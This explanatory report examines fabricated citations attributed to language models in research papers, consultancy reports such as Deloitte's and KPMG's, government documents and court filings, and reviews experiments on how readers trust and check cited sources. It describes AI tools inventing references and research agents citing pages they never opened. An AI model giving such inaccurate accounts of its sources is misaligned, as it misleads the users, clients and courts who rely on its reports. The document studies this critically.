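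Independent researchers found a similar problem in the neighbouring field of language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from three of the field's conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 had at least one reference to a work that doesn't seem to exist, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. Naddaf and Quill report that the share of affected papers rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025.

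The number of false references an audit reports depends heavily on how strictly people check what the software flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30, in 14 papers. All the confirmed cases were in the newest part of the data. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

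### Whether language models caused the rise

Authors got references wrong long before ChatGPT. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues cite systematic reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. That figure includes every kind of error, even a misspelled name or a wrong year in a reference to a real article. An automated audit can misclassify some of these as fabrications. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of survey papers on AI, therefore sorts unmatched references into broken links, probable misreadings by the software, and "ghosts" that resemble no known work. But ordinary carelessness should produce a steady rate of errors, whereas the share of affected papers in the *Lancet* audit rose tenfold in about three years.

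A change in which papers the archives include could produce a rise in false references, for instance if PubMed Central had added less careful journals. Topaz and colleagues don't rule this out, but Zhao and colleagues found the increase in four archives that collect and process papers differently. One of them, SSRN, had recently added many papers from outside social science, and the increase remained when Zhao and colleagues excluded those papers.

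Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, are a more serious rival explanation. Topaz and colleagues found two authors who shared 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on topics as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. If mills caused most of the rise in fabricated references, we would expect many papers to be full of them. But on arXiv, the share of papers with half or more of their references unmatched rose by 0.1 percentage points, while the share with up to a tenth unmatched rose by 3.6 points. Mills can also use language models, so both explanations may apply to the same paper.

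The rise in invented references only loosely matches the timing of language models' spread. Topaz and colleagues argue that models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023, and that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the effect should appear from mid-2024. But an author who used ChatGPT in early 2023 could have been in print that autumn. The steepest rise in arXiv preprints also began in mid-2024, even though preprints don't have to wait for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of tools that search the web and insert citations automatically. Such tools usually invent a smaller share of references than a model working from memory, but the total could still grow if authors use them to write far more of the reference list.

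Better evidence comes from the papers' own prose. Zhao and colleagues ran Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, on a 10% sample of arXiv abstracts. Subfields with more AI writing had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern. Among broader fields, the rate of fabricated references was highest in the social sciences and computer science, where other studies report heavy use of language models.

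Affected papers often came from newcomers. Their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up in yearly output. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of nonexistent references. These patterns are consistent with inexperienced researchers using language models to write more, although such researchers may also know the literature less well and so fail to notice a title that doesn't exist.

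The names in the fabricated references also suggest that the references came from language models. When the names matched real researchers, those researchers had published 69% more papers than the ones named in comparable genuine references. A model that tends to output names common in its training data would produce this pattern, but an author mistyping a reference would not.

None of this proves that a model wrote any particular reference, which usually takes an admission. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, noticed that a paper in a dental journal had cited one of his preprints as an article in *Nature*, with a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the citation was a corrupted version of a language model's suggestion, and that the team had independently reviewed and verified all the references the model suggested.

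### Authors, reviewers and editors as readers

Goldman reports that every NeurIPS paper had at least three reviewers and that in 2025 the organisers told them to flag hallucinations. The conference still accepted the 53 papers. Its board replied that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may have asked a model to format a half-remembered reference. At ICLR 2026, another leading conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for a manual check. The chairs rejected the manuscripts with confirmed hallucinated references but wouldn't say how many. In an earlier search of ICLR submissions, GPTZero had found 50 such references that reviewers had missed.

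Journals seem to miss most of the fabricated references in the preprints they publish. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. In PubMed Central, the least influential journals had the highest rates and the most influential had the lowest. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

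The 85.3% covers only papers that journals accepted, so it doesn't measure how many others editors rejected. Grounded AI's chief executive told Naddaf and Quill that the company's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Publishers may be catching these references, or they may be rejecting weak papers for other reasons and filtering out the references by accident. Something similar to this accidental filtering happens on arXiv, where moderators often judge a submission from its title and abstract. The papers they rejected had a fabrication rate of 2.2% in August 2025, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references still got past moderation.

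An audit can't show whether a reviewer looked at a fabricated reference and believed it or never read the reference list. The old error rate of one in four suggests that many reviewers never check, and Topaz and colleagues conclude that verifying references is not a standard part of peer review. Reviewers who weigh the effort of checking against the benefit to themselves would be expected to skip it, because checking fifty references could take hours and a false one mostly harms other people.

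When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking."

Searching for a title is becoming a less reliable way to check that a reference exists, because fabricated titles may now appear in Google Scholar. Google Scholar creates some entries solely from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication.

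## Cases from consultancies, governments and courts

In July 2025 the Australian government published a report it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000. The report covered the government's system for automatically penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read part of it and found a book credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at his university. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. Rudge told the Associated Press that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

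### Two Deloitte reports for governments

Rudge alerted journalists, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in late August, about seven weeks after publication. Shmatko, Esau and Cui later checked the report's 141 references in *Deloitte's Citation Situation & GPTZero's Citation Solution*. They count 19 hallucinated references in one place and 20 in another. Their table lists 20, which cite 13 different works. The government department's review found more than 50 suspect references. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

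Deloitte cited a non-existent book by Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, six times, each time with page numbers. It listed the publisher as Federation Press and the year as 2021. Crawford's real book is *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*, which Federation Press published in 2017. Deloitte also cited a speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry", a name that combines those of the judge Melissa Perry and the academic Natalie Cujes.

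Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI system, and refunded A$98,000, or 22% of the fee. (Raconteur, in an article about errors of this kind, gives the refund as A$440,000, which was the value of the whole contract.)

Deloitte's Canadian firm had a similar problem with a 526-page plan for health care staffing. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid just under C$1.6 million for the plan and released it in May 2025. Six months later a local news outlet, The Independent, found that the plan cited papers that don't exist. It listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, as an author of one of them. She had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). Deloitte Canada replied that it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support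 a small number of research citations", and promised corrections.

Both firms insisted that the errors didn't affect their findings. That may be true, but if a firm can delete a source without changing the conclusion, the conclusion never rested on that source, and the reference misled readers about the evidence. This defence is weakest in the Canadian case, because The Independent found that Deloitte had used non-existent papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness.

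### Reports that firms published themselves

Firms published the other exposed reports under their own names, partly to attract business, and no client paid for them. GPTZero found the errors with its citation-checking software. The table lists these reports alongside the two Deloitte reports.

| Report | Who paid | Main faults reported | Who found them | Time in public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
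| Deloitte Australia, welfare penalties | Australian government | About 20 references to works nobody can find | An academic, then a newspaper | 7 weeks | Firm corrected it and refunded A$98,000 |
| Deloitte Canada, health staffing | Provincial government | At least 4 references to non-existent papers | A local news outlet | 6 months | Firm promised corrections |
| EY Canada, loyalty fraud | The firm | 16 of 27 references to sources that seem not to exist | GPTZero | About 6 months | Firm withdrew it |
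| KPMG, customer experience and AI | The firm | Only 5 of 45 references judged accurate | GPTZero | 8 months | Firm withdrew it |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | The firm | 4 fake references and many unsupported claims | GPTZero | Over 18 months for the oldest | Firm said it was updating references |
| Accenture and IE University, AI in African farming | The publishers | 15 of 89 references invented or merged from several sources | GPTZero | 1 year | Firm promised a corrected edition |

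EY Canada's report was about fraud in loyalty programmes, such as airline miles. EY removed it and said that it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that the work had no connection to any client, as The Indian Express reports in *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

A reader could have caught one of the errors in EY's report without opening a source. The summary puts the value of all loyalty points at $200 billion and the unused share at 30% to 50%, which makes the unused points worth $60 billion to $100 billion. Page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. The first version cites a Forbes article and the second a McKinsey report, and GPTZero found that neither exists.

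Some of GPTZero's verdicts on EY's links are less certain. It marks one link to a technology news site as hallucinated because the page doesn't open, though it concedes that the site may have removed the article. Rao and colleagues would have looked for an archived copy before deciding. Even if a few such links were once real, the report's sourcing would still be poor, since GPTZero also found that more than half of the titles in the report's source list match no real work.

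Most of the 45 references in KPMG's report resemble real web pages. GPTZero judged five of them accurate, though it noted a wrong year or author for three of those five. It found wrong titles or other faulty details in 28 and couldn't confidently match the remaining 12 to a source.

GPTZero then compared the claims with the 33 sources it had identified. The sources fully supported 12 claims, partly supported 7 and did not support 14. The accuracy of a reference was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim, so checking only the references would have missed claims that their sources did not fully support. Of the 16 references that GPTZero called hallucinated, 6 resembled a source that fully supported the claim. Of the 5 it called accurate, only 1 cited a source that fully supported the claim.

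UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London also told the Financial Times that KPMG's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, according to The Indian Express article *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. KPMG withdrew the report and said it expects staff to check AI content against independent sources. The report's 55% figure also conflicts with KPMG's own published number, as the earlier comparison of chief executive surveys showed.

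GPTZero found only four fake references in the four PwC Middle East reports, but unsupported claims were a larger problem. One report describes a PwC system called "Citizen Pulse" and claims that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use it. None of the cited pages mention it. GPTZero found traces of Australian surveys with the same name, but nothing connecting them to the system in the report. Another report states that China has 13 million public charging points for electric cars and cites the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. Kundu writes in *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* that a third report relied on a teenager's blog post for its account of a JPMorgan project. PwC Middle East said that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations", which doesn't address whether the claims are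 true.

In the report by Accenture and IE University, three of the 15 faulted references lead only to organisations' home pages. A fourth names a journal that two large research databases don't list, according to Dagens PS. GPTZero also judged nine factual claims wrong or unsupported, including the ranks of Ghana and Uganda discussed earlier. Accenture denies that AI was to blame.

### One reference beside its source

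One of KPMG's references shows why such errors are easy to miss. It credits "Advancing AI with Azure OpenAI Service" to the Dutch telecoms company KPN, and lists the publisher as "Microsoft Customer Story" and the year as 2025. The closest real page that GPTZero found is on Microsoft's site, titled "KPN transforms its operations and empowers its workforce using Azure OpenAI".

| Part of the reference | Comparison with the real page |
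|---|---|
| Publisher | Right |
| Company and product | Right |
| Author | Wrong: KPN is the subject of the page, not its author |
| Title | Wrong, but a fair description of the page |
| Support for the claim | None: the "agents" on the page are people, not software |

A search for the exact title would fail. Most readers would then try a few of the words, find a Microsoft page about KPN and Azure OpenAI, and reasonably conclude that they had the right source. They might also search the page for "agents" and find the word. Only someone who read the surrounding sentences would notice that the word refers to human staff and that KPMG had used the page as evidence for AI agents.

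This is a garbled reference combined with an unsupported citation. The non-existent book attributed to Crawford is a different kind of error, because there is no source to find. But it looks right for a similar reason. Crawford is an expert on public law, the publisher has published her work, and the title starts with the same words as her real book. Shmatko and colleagues found that nearly all the false references in Deloitte's Australian report were distorted or combined versions of real sources. They spent almost an hour arguing over how to classify one of these references.

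### Official documents

Governments have also published false references in reports prepared without a consultancy. In May 2025 the US presidential commission to "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) released a report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS reported within days that some of the studies it cited did not exist. TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI* describes the MAHA footnotes as "garbled or fabricated". The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues", which cannot explain citations to nonexistent studies. The White House posted a corrected version.

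In *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, Bhattacharya (2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments. A false source in an official document does more damage than one in a marketing report, because officials may act on it and other authors tend to cite government documents without checking their sources.

### Court filings

Courts offer better evidence than consultancies do, because a judge can order lawyers to explain where a false reference came from. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. Two lawyers submitted cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned the lawyers in 2023, as Mint recounts in *Deloitte's AI blunder in Australia should caution early adopters of this tech*. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases.

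In the same year, a British tribunal dealt with a case in which a taxpayer representing herself cited decisions that neither the tribunal nor the tax authority could find. She accepted that ChatGPT might have produced them, and the tribunal believed that she hadn't known they were false. According to Blomfield's *Synthetic Counsel and the Hallucination Defence*, the High Court had made clear by 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, that lawyers could not expect the same leniency.

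In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the largest law firms, apologised to a New York court after a filing misquoted the US bankruptcy code and cited cases incorrectly. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had identified the errors, only some of which came from AI, according to Mondaq's *Bad Lawyering, Or The Tech's Fault?*.

The British case *Cork v Smith* shows in unusual detail how a false authority reaches a court. In March 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court to move a set of insolvency cases from one practitioner to another and to release the outgoing practitioner from liability. The judge asked what power he had to order the release. According to Mondaq's *A Message To (Young) Lawyers*, the firm replied on 30 March with what looked like a quotation from the insolvency rules. The judge looked up the rule and found that it gave him no such power.

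When the judge queried the wording, Pinsent Masons answered that it was a "summary conclusion" drawn from several rules, which he found "impossible to accept". A junior lawyer had used an AI tool for the research, which produced the invented wording, and had also used AI to prepare the second letter, which defended it. The chat records contained repeated warnings to check the tool's answers against official sources. The lawyer's supervisors did not know about the AI use and had not properly checked the work. The firm apologised and reported itself to its regulator, according to Legal Cheek's *Pinsent Masons slammed by judge over junior lawyer's AI blunder* (2026).

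Courts have penalized lawyers in different ways. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360 reports in *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A Swedish court reduced a lawyer's fee over invented sources, according to Dagens PS.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps an international database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. On 2 June 2026, it included nearly 600 instances involving lawyers, more than 460 of which had led to professional sanctions. Most of the cases in the database involved people without a lawyer. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 cases by late October 2026, up from 38 in an earlier article (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).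 His total includes suspected as well as confirmed cases.

These counts show that the problem is widespread in courts, but their growth is harder to interpret because lawyers and judges now know what to look for. They would find more false authorities even if the number submitted stayed the same. Lee treats his own count as a minimum.

### Who noticed, and how

People who knew the subject spotted many of these errors before anyone had checked the reference list systematically. Rudge knew what his colleague worked on, Tomblin Murphy knew whom she had written papers with, and UBS and Transport for London knew what software they used. The judge in *Cork v Smith* doubted the power before he looked up the rule.

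A real expert's name makes a fabricated reference convincing to most readers, but the expert or a colleague may read it and know that it is false. A reference with an unknown author would be less persuasive but might go undetected longer. Clients are among the readers least likely to notice a false reference, because they often hire consultants for knowledge they lack.

Dagens PS points out that someone outside the firm found the errors in all the consultancy cases it lists. Errors that employees catch before publication don't become news, so a list of scandals will consist almost entirely of errors that outsiders found, however good the internal checks are. The list is therefore not evidence that firms never check their own work, but it does show that the checks failed for these reports, usually for many references at once.

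Errors also come to light faster in court filings than in consultancy reports. In a lawsuit, the other side has a financial reason to look up every authority. Nobody has that incentive to check a free report on loyalty points, which may explain why EY's stayed online for about half a year.

### Whether AI tools repeat the false claims

GPTZero argues that reports like EY's "poison the well" because AI tools find them online and repeat their false claims to users. Its evidence in the EY case is how ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity answered one question about the average time it takes to detect loyalty fraud. Screenshots show all three citing the EY report.

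This shows that the tools can use a report full of invented sources without detecting them. A search system probably rates such a report as more reliable when it appears on a well-known firm's website, just as a person does.

But the screenshots don't show how often it happens. Few web pages are likely to discuss so narrow a question, so a search is more likely to return EY's report. GPTZero also doesn't say what the correct detection time is, or trace the figure to a source as it does for several of the report's other statistics. The test therefore shows that the tools repeated a figure from an unreliable report, but not that the figure was false. GPTZero offers similar screenshots for KPMG's report and one of PwC's, making eight conversations in total, but doesn't give the results of any other questions.

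The evidence that people repeat the claims is stronger. GPTZero found claims from KPMG's report, including the 55% figure, in coverage by several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper. A Canberra Times article that mentioned EY's report ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. EY and KPMG have withdrawn their reports, but that doesn't correct the articles that drew on them.

EY's report had picked up a false source from elsewhere. Its reference to a non-existent McKinsey report appears word for word in a blog post that Financial IT, a British online magazine, published six months earlier. It is unknown whether a person or a model copied the reference into EY's report, but either could have copied it accurately. Web search doesn't protect against this, because it returns a real page that contains the fabricated reference. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls such references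 "second-hand hallucinations".

### How sure we can be that a model was responsible

The evidence of AI use ranges from chat records to guesswork. In *Cork v Smith* it is strong, because the court saw the junior lawyer's exchanges with the AI tool. Deloitte admitted using AI in both of its reports, although the Australian firm never accepted that AI had produced the false references. One link in a PwC report contains the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which is good evidence that someone found that source through ChatGPT but doesn't show who wrote the text around it.

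The evidence of AI use in the KPMG and EY reports is largely the kinds of mistakes they contain. GPTZero argues that a person wouldn't paraphrase title after title, or repeatedly list the subject of an article as its author. This argument is persuasive when most of a reference list has such mistakes, but less so for a single reference, since people also write down titles from memory. Nine references in KPMG's list are in a different format from the rest, and they include four of the five that GPTZero judged accurate, so more than one person or tool may have worked on the list.

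GPTZero's own detector also gives a 72% chance that AI wrote the whole of EY's report and an 84% chance for one of PwC's. These percentages add little evidence beyond the errors that anyone can check.

Accenture's denial is harder to assess. A careless person could paste the address of a home page instead of the document. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for citing a journal that seems not to exist, although small journals are sometimes missing from the databases. A false reference alone can't show whether AI was used. Lee cautions in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* that AI use has not been confirmed in every suspected British court case either.

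GPTZero has a commercial interest in reporting these errors. Its articles advertise the software that found them, and in the one on Deloitte it calculates that the product would have saved the firm about A$5,000 per false reference. According to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, a communications firm sent journalists a press release about the EY investigation with the 72% figure in the subject line. GPTZero also uses "hallucination" broadly, counting even a real source with a paraphrased title, and it admits that its tool flags anything it can't find online, which produces false alarms.

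GPTZero's main findings hold up reasonably well despite this. It lists the references it faults, so readers can look them up. The Financial Times verified the PwC findings before they became public, as eWeek reports in *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*. EY and KPMG withdrew their reports, and Accenture accepts that its report contains errors, though it disputes their cause.

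### Why these cases give no error rate

GPTZero runs an automated search of reports published by large firms and writes about the ones with serious problems. It doesn't disclose how many reports the search covered. Six bad reports would suggest a crisis if it had searched 60, but only occasional carelessness if it had searched 6,000.

In a survey by Britain's Management Consultancies Association, 76% of member firms reported using AI for research and information gathering, according to Raconteur. That makes errors possible in many reports, but the figure doesn't measure how many firms check the results.

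The evidence includes almost no reports that consultancies wrote for private clients. Deloitte's two faulty reports came to light because governments published them, and the other known cases were free to download. Outside academics and detection firms won't read a confidential market study, and a client who finds a false reference in one has little reason to announce it.

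## Experiments on citations, trust and checking

A manager who copies a false figure from a consultancy's report into her own presentation may never have doubted it, or may have doubted it but had no time to check. The error spreads either way, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which happened.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, separate three responses that researchers often conflate: doubting an answer, verifying it against a source, and relying on it in a decision. None of these guarantees another, so a result on one can't stand in for a result on the others. A lawyer may verify a case he doesn't doubt because the court requires it, and a student who is short of time may rely on a figure she doubts. Experimenters usually measure doubt by trust ratings, verification by clicks, and reliance by whether people adopt the answer.

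### Trust in answers with citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust in a chatbot. The team, from the University of Notre Dame and Deloitte, recruited 303 people online. Each typed in ten questions of their own, read GPT-4's answers (cut to three sentences) and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10.

The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when participants moved the mouse over it. Some participants saw relevant addresses, which software found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others saw random addresses taken from answers to earlier participants' questions.

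Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation made a statistically significant difference, but five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one. The gain of about 0.4 points is modest, given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of more than 2. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result.

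Ding and colleagues also conclude that relevance matters, because random citations lowered trust by 0.27 points compared with relevant ones. This is hard to believe, since the two kinds look identical until someone moves the mouse over the citation number, and participants did that for only about one answer in ten. Those answers would have had to lose nearly 3 points each to lower the average by 0.27, yet the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Chance differences between the groups are a more likely explanation. The abstract's claim that even random citations raise trust is also weakly supported, because their estimated advantage over no citations in the same regression is only about 0.13 points.

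*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence on bad links. Li and Aral showed a representative sample of 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI summaries on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccine schedules. Reference links raised both trust and willingness to share the answer, and broken or hallucinated links raised them as much as valid ones. We would expect this if few people click, since readers can't know a link is broken without opening it. When the topics were analyzed separately, though, only three of the nine showed a significant increase in trust.

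The same experiment bears on automation bias. Li and Aral presented identical information as either AI output or ordinary search results, and people were less willing to share the AI version. They also trusted it less, although that result did not hold in one of the robustness checks. If people deferred to AI simply because it is AI, they should have trusted the AI version more and been more willing to share it. An ordinary search engine is also a machine, so the experiment doesn't test machine against human authorship.

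Source labels may also have little effect on trust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Adding source icons did not significantly raise trust, perhaps because an icon in a picture is a weaker cue than a working link.

### Whether checking lowers trust

Ding and colleagues start from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust people is to stop monitoring them. If the same is true of readers, they should check the answers they trust least. The team counted moving the mouse over a citation as a check, and found that checked answers did get lower ratings.

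This result doesn't show whether checking lowered the ratings. Participants may have looked at the address because they already doubted the answer, or they may have looked out of curiosity, seen an irrelevant website and given a lower rating. Some questions, or some people, may also produce both more checking and lower ratings. Participants gave their rating after any check, so the rating can't show whether their doubt came before it. The regression adjusts for age, politics and similar traits, but not for how cautious someone is. To find the effect of checking, an experimenter would have to assign it at random, for instance by opening the source automatically for half the readers.

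Ding and colleagues conclude that participants trusted answers whose random citations they had checked no more than answers without citations. The first group of answers averaged 7.55 for trust and the second 7.73. The p-value is 0.38, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 38% of the time if there were no real difference.

That conclusion is reasonable. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of about 0.4 points, so the true difference probably lies between 0.6 points lower and 0.2 points higher. The usual gain of about 0.4 points from having citations falls outside that range. The participants who looked at the citation may have been the sceptical ones, who would have given low ratings anyway, so the result doesn't show that the gain vanished because people saw that the citation was irrelevant. Their ratings of later answers also didn't fall after they had checked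 a random citation, which suggests that many didn't notice the mismatch or didn't hold it against the chatbot.

Moving the mouse over a citation is also a poor measure of verification. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 made at least one check, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Five citations give people more to check, but they are also easier to pass the mouse over by accident. Even someone who does it deliberately sees only an address, and can't tell from that whether the page supports the claim.

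In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, people who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more links and spent less time on each task. This is probably because people click for different purposes. Someone who likes an answer may open a link to read more about the subject rather than to check the answer.

### Sources and wrong answers

Trust ratings matter less than whether people end up believing something false, which Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult trivia questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta answered each question. Half of its answers were wrong, but participants didn't know this. Some answers included a paragraph of explanation, some had three links, and some had both. All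 the links led to real, relevant pages. Participants could open them but could not run their own searches.

| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than bare right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

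Links improved judgement in both columns, while explanations made people agree more whether Theta was right or wrong. A generated research summary most resembles the last row because it offers both prose and links. In that row, people still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers. Links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When it gave no explanation, links raised their confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although fewer than a third of those answers were correct.

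Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so the 13-point gap may partly reflect differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't. If careful people click more, it is even more surprising that those who clicked still answered incorrectly 63% of the time. They may have opened the least useful of the three pages, or skimmed past the relevant line.

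People who clicked on a source also rated Theta's justifications lower. Kim and colleagues leave open whether participants clicked because the justification seemed weak or saw that it was weak after reading the source. The mouse data have the same ambiguity.

### How often people open a source

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, observed how people use references in nine commercial chatbots. They asked 12 undergraduates to study answers and evaluate their accuracy, without mentioning the references. Rates of hovering and clicking were below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The main text doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so clicking 12% of references would mean students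 opened about one per answer. If the figure is instead a percentage of answers, they opened no references in about seven out of eight answers.

The twelve students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even though the quality of the references varied widely. On a scale from 1 to 4, ChatGPT's references scored 3.25 for accuracy, Claude's 3.23 and Qwen's 2.27. Students often accepted answers, including Qwen's, without looking at the references. They may have been satisfied because they didn't notice the bad references, but an answer can also be correct and satisfying when its references are poor. Twelve students are too few to show whether satisfaction falls slightly as references get worse.

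Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records of 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. Of those searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment in which people wrote essays with a chatbot that cited sources.

| Study | Activity | Measure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
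| Kim and colleagues | Trivia questions | Opened at least one of three links | 25.8% of answers with links |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging ChatGPT's answers | Clicked on a reference | About 12% |
| Ding and colleagues | Asking their own questions | Moved the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| *Seeing to Think?* | Writing an essay | Clicks on citation markers | 0.8 to 4.0 per person, with about 26 citations shown |
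| Pew Research Center | Ordinary Google searches | Clicked on a link in the AI summary | 1% of visits |

The 1% figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers could match clicks only to the first three links in each summary, and most summaries had at least three. But even a true rate three times as high would be only 3%. In the essay experiment, the highest number came from a design that hid the source details until the writer clicked, so some of those clicks may have been to find out what the source was.

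People describe themselves as more diligent than the browsing records suggest. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, and 94.7% said they verify its answers some of the time. Only 14 said they always do. The two findings are compatible, since someone who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say "sometimes". Respondents also most often checked by looking the matter up elsewhere online, which a count of clicks on citations misses.

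Some readers may not click a link because they take it as proof that the AI did the research. A 17-year-old whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link makes it seem that the AI "actually went in and did research". But models often cite pages they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that two OpenAI models opened between 9% and 30% of the links they cited, depending on the model and the set of questions, and two of Anthropic's Claude models opened less than 4%. All four mostly relied on what the search results showed about the pages they cited.

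### When skipping the check is sensible

A low click rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless. The cost account predicts that people will skip a check when an error would do them little harm, and this is probably true of most Google searches. Search engineers call it "good abandonment" when a user finds the answer on the results page and leaves without clicking. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes one change to a search engine that increased clicks but reduced estimated good abandonment, and another that did the opposite. More clicks can therefore mean that the page served people worse.

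People also say they are more careful when the stakes are high. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% said they double-check when a subject is important or high-stakes. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) wrote that they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge. Pew Research Center found that people ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an AI summary and 16% of pages without one. Many of those who stopped at a summary presumably had what they needed, although the records don't show whether the summary was right.

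However, selective checking prevents errors only if people can tell which answers need it, and the experiments suggest that they can't. Kim and colleagues' participants opened links about as often when Theta was right (28.2% without an explanation and 25.0% with one) as when it was wrong (27.9% and 22.1%). Warren and colleagues' participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and incorrect answers at 3.63 before they were told which were correct. One incorrect answer advised watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

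Deciding what to check based on the stakes is easier, because readers usually know what they will use an answer for. They can reasonably ignore the links under a gardening tip and open the ones under a drug dose. By the same rule, they have little justification for not checking a report that will guide a client's or a government's decision.

### From quiz questions to a signed report

None of these experiments put participants in the position of someone who signs a report. Kim and colleagues paid every participant $3.75 whether their answers were right or wrong, whereas someone whose name or licence is at risk has more reason to check. Being watched may also make people check more. In a preliminary study, 16 people talked through their reasoning while using ChatGPT, and the rate of source clicking was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

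Checking a report also takes much more work than checking one of Theta's answers, which each made one main claim and linked to relevant pages. Participants who opened a link spent about one minute longer on the question than those who didn't. A report makes many claims, and its sources are often long PDFs in which the relevant passage is hard to find. The essay writers, whose task was closer to working with a report, had about 26 citations available and clicked on few of them.

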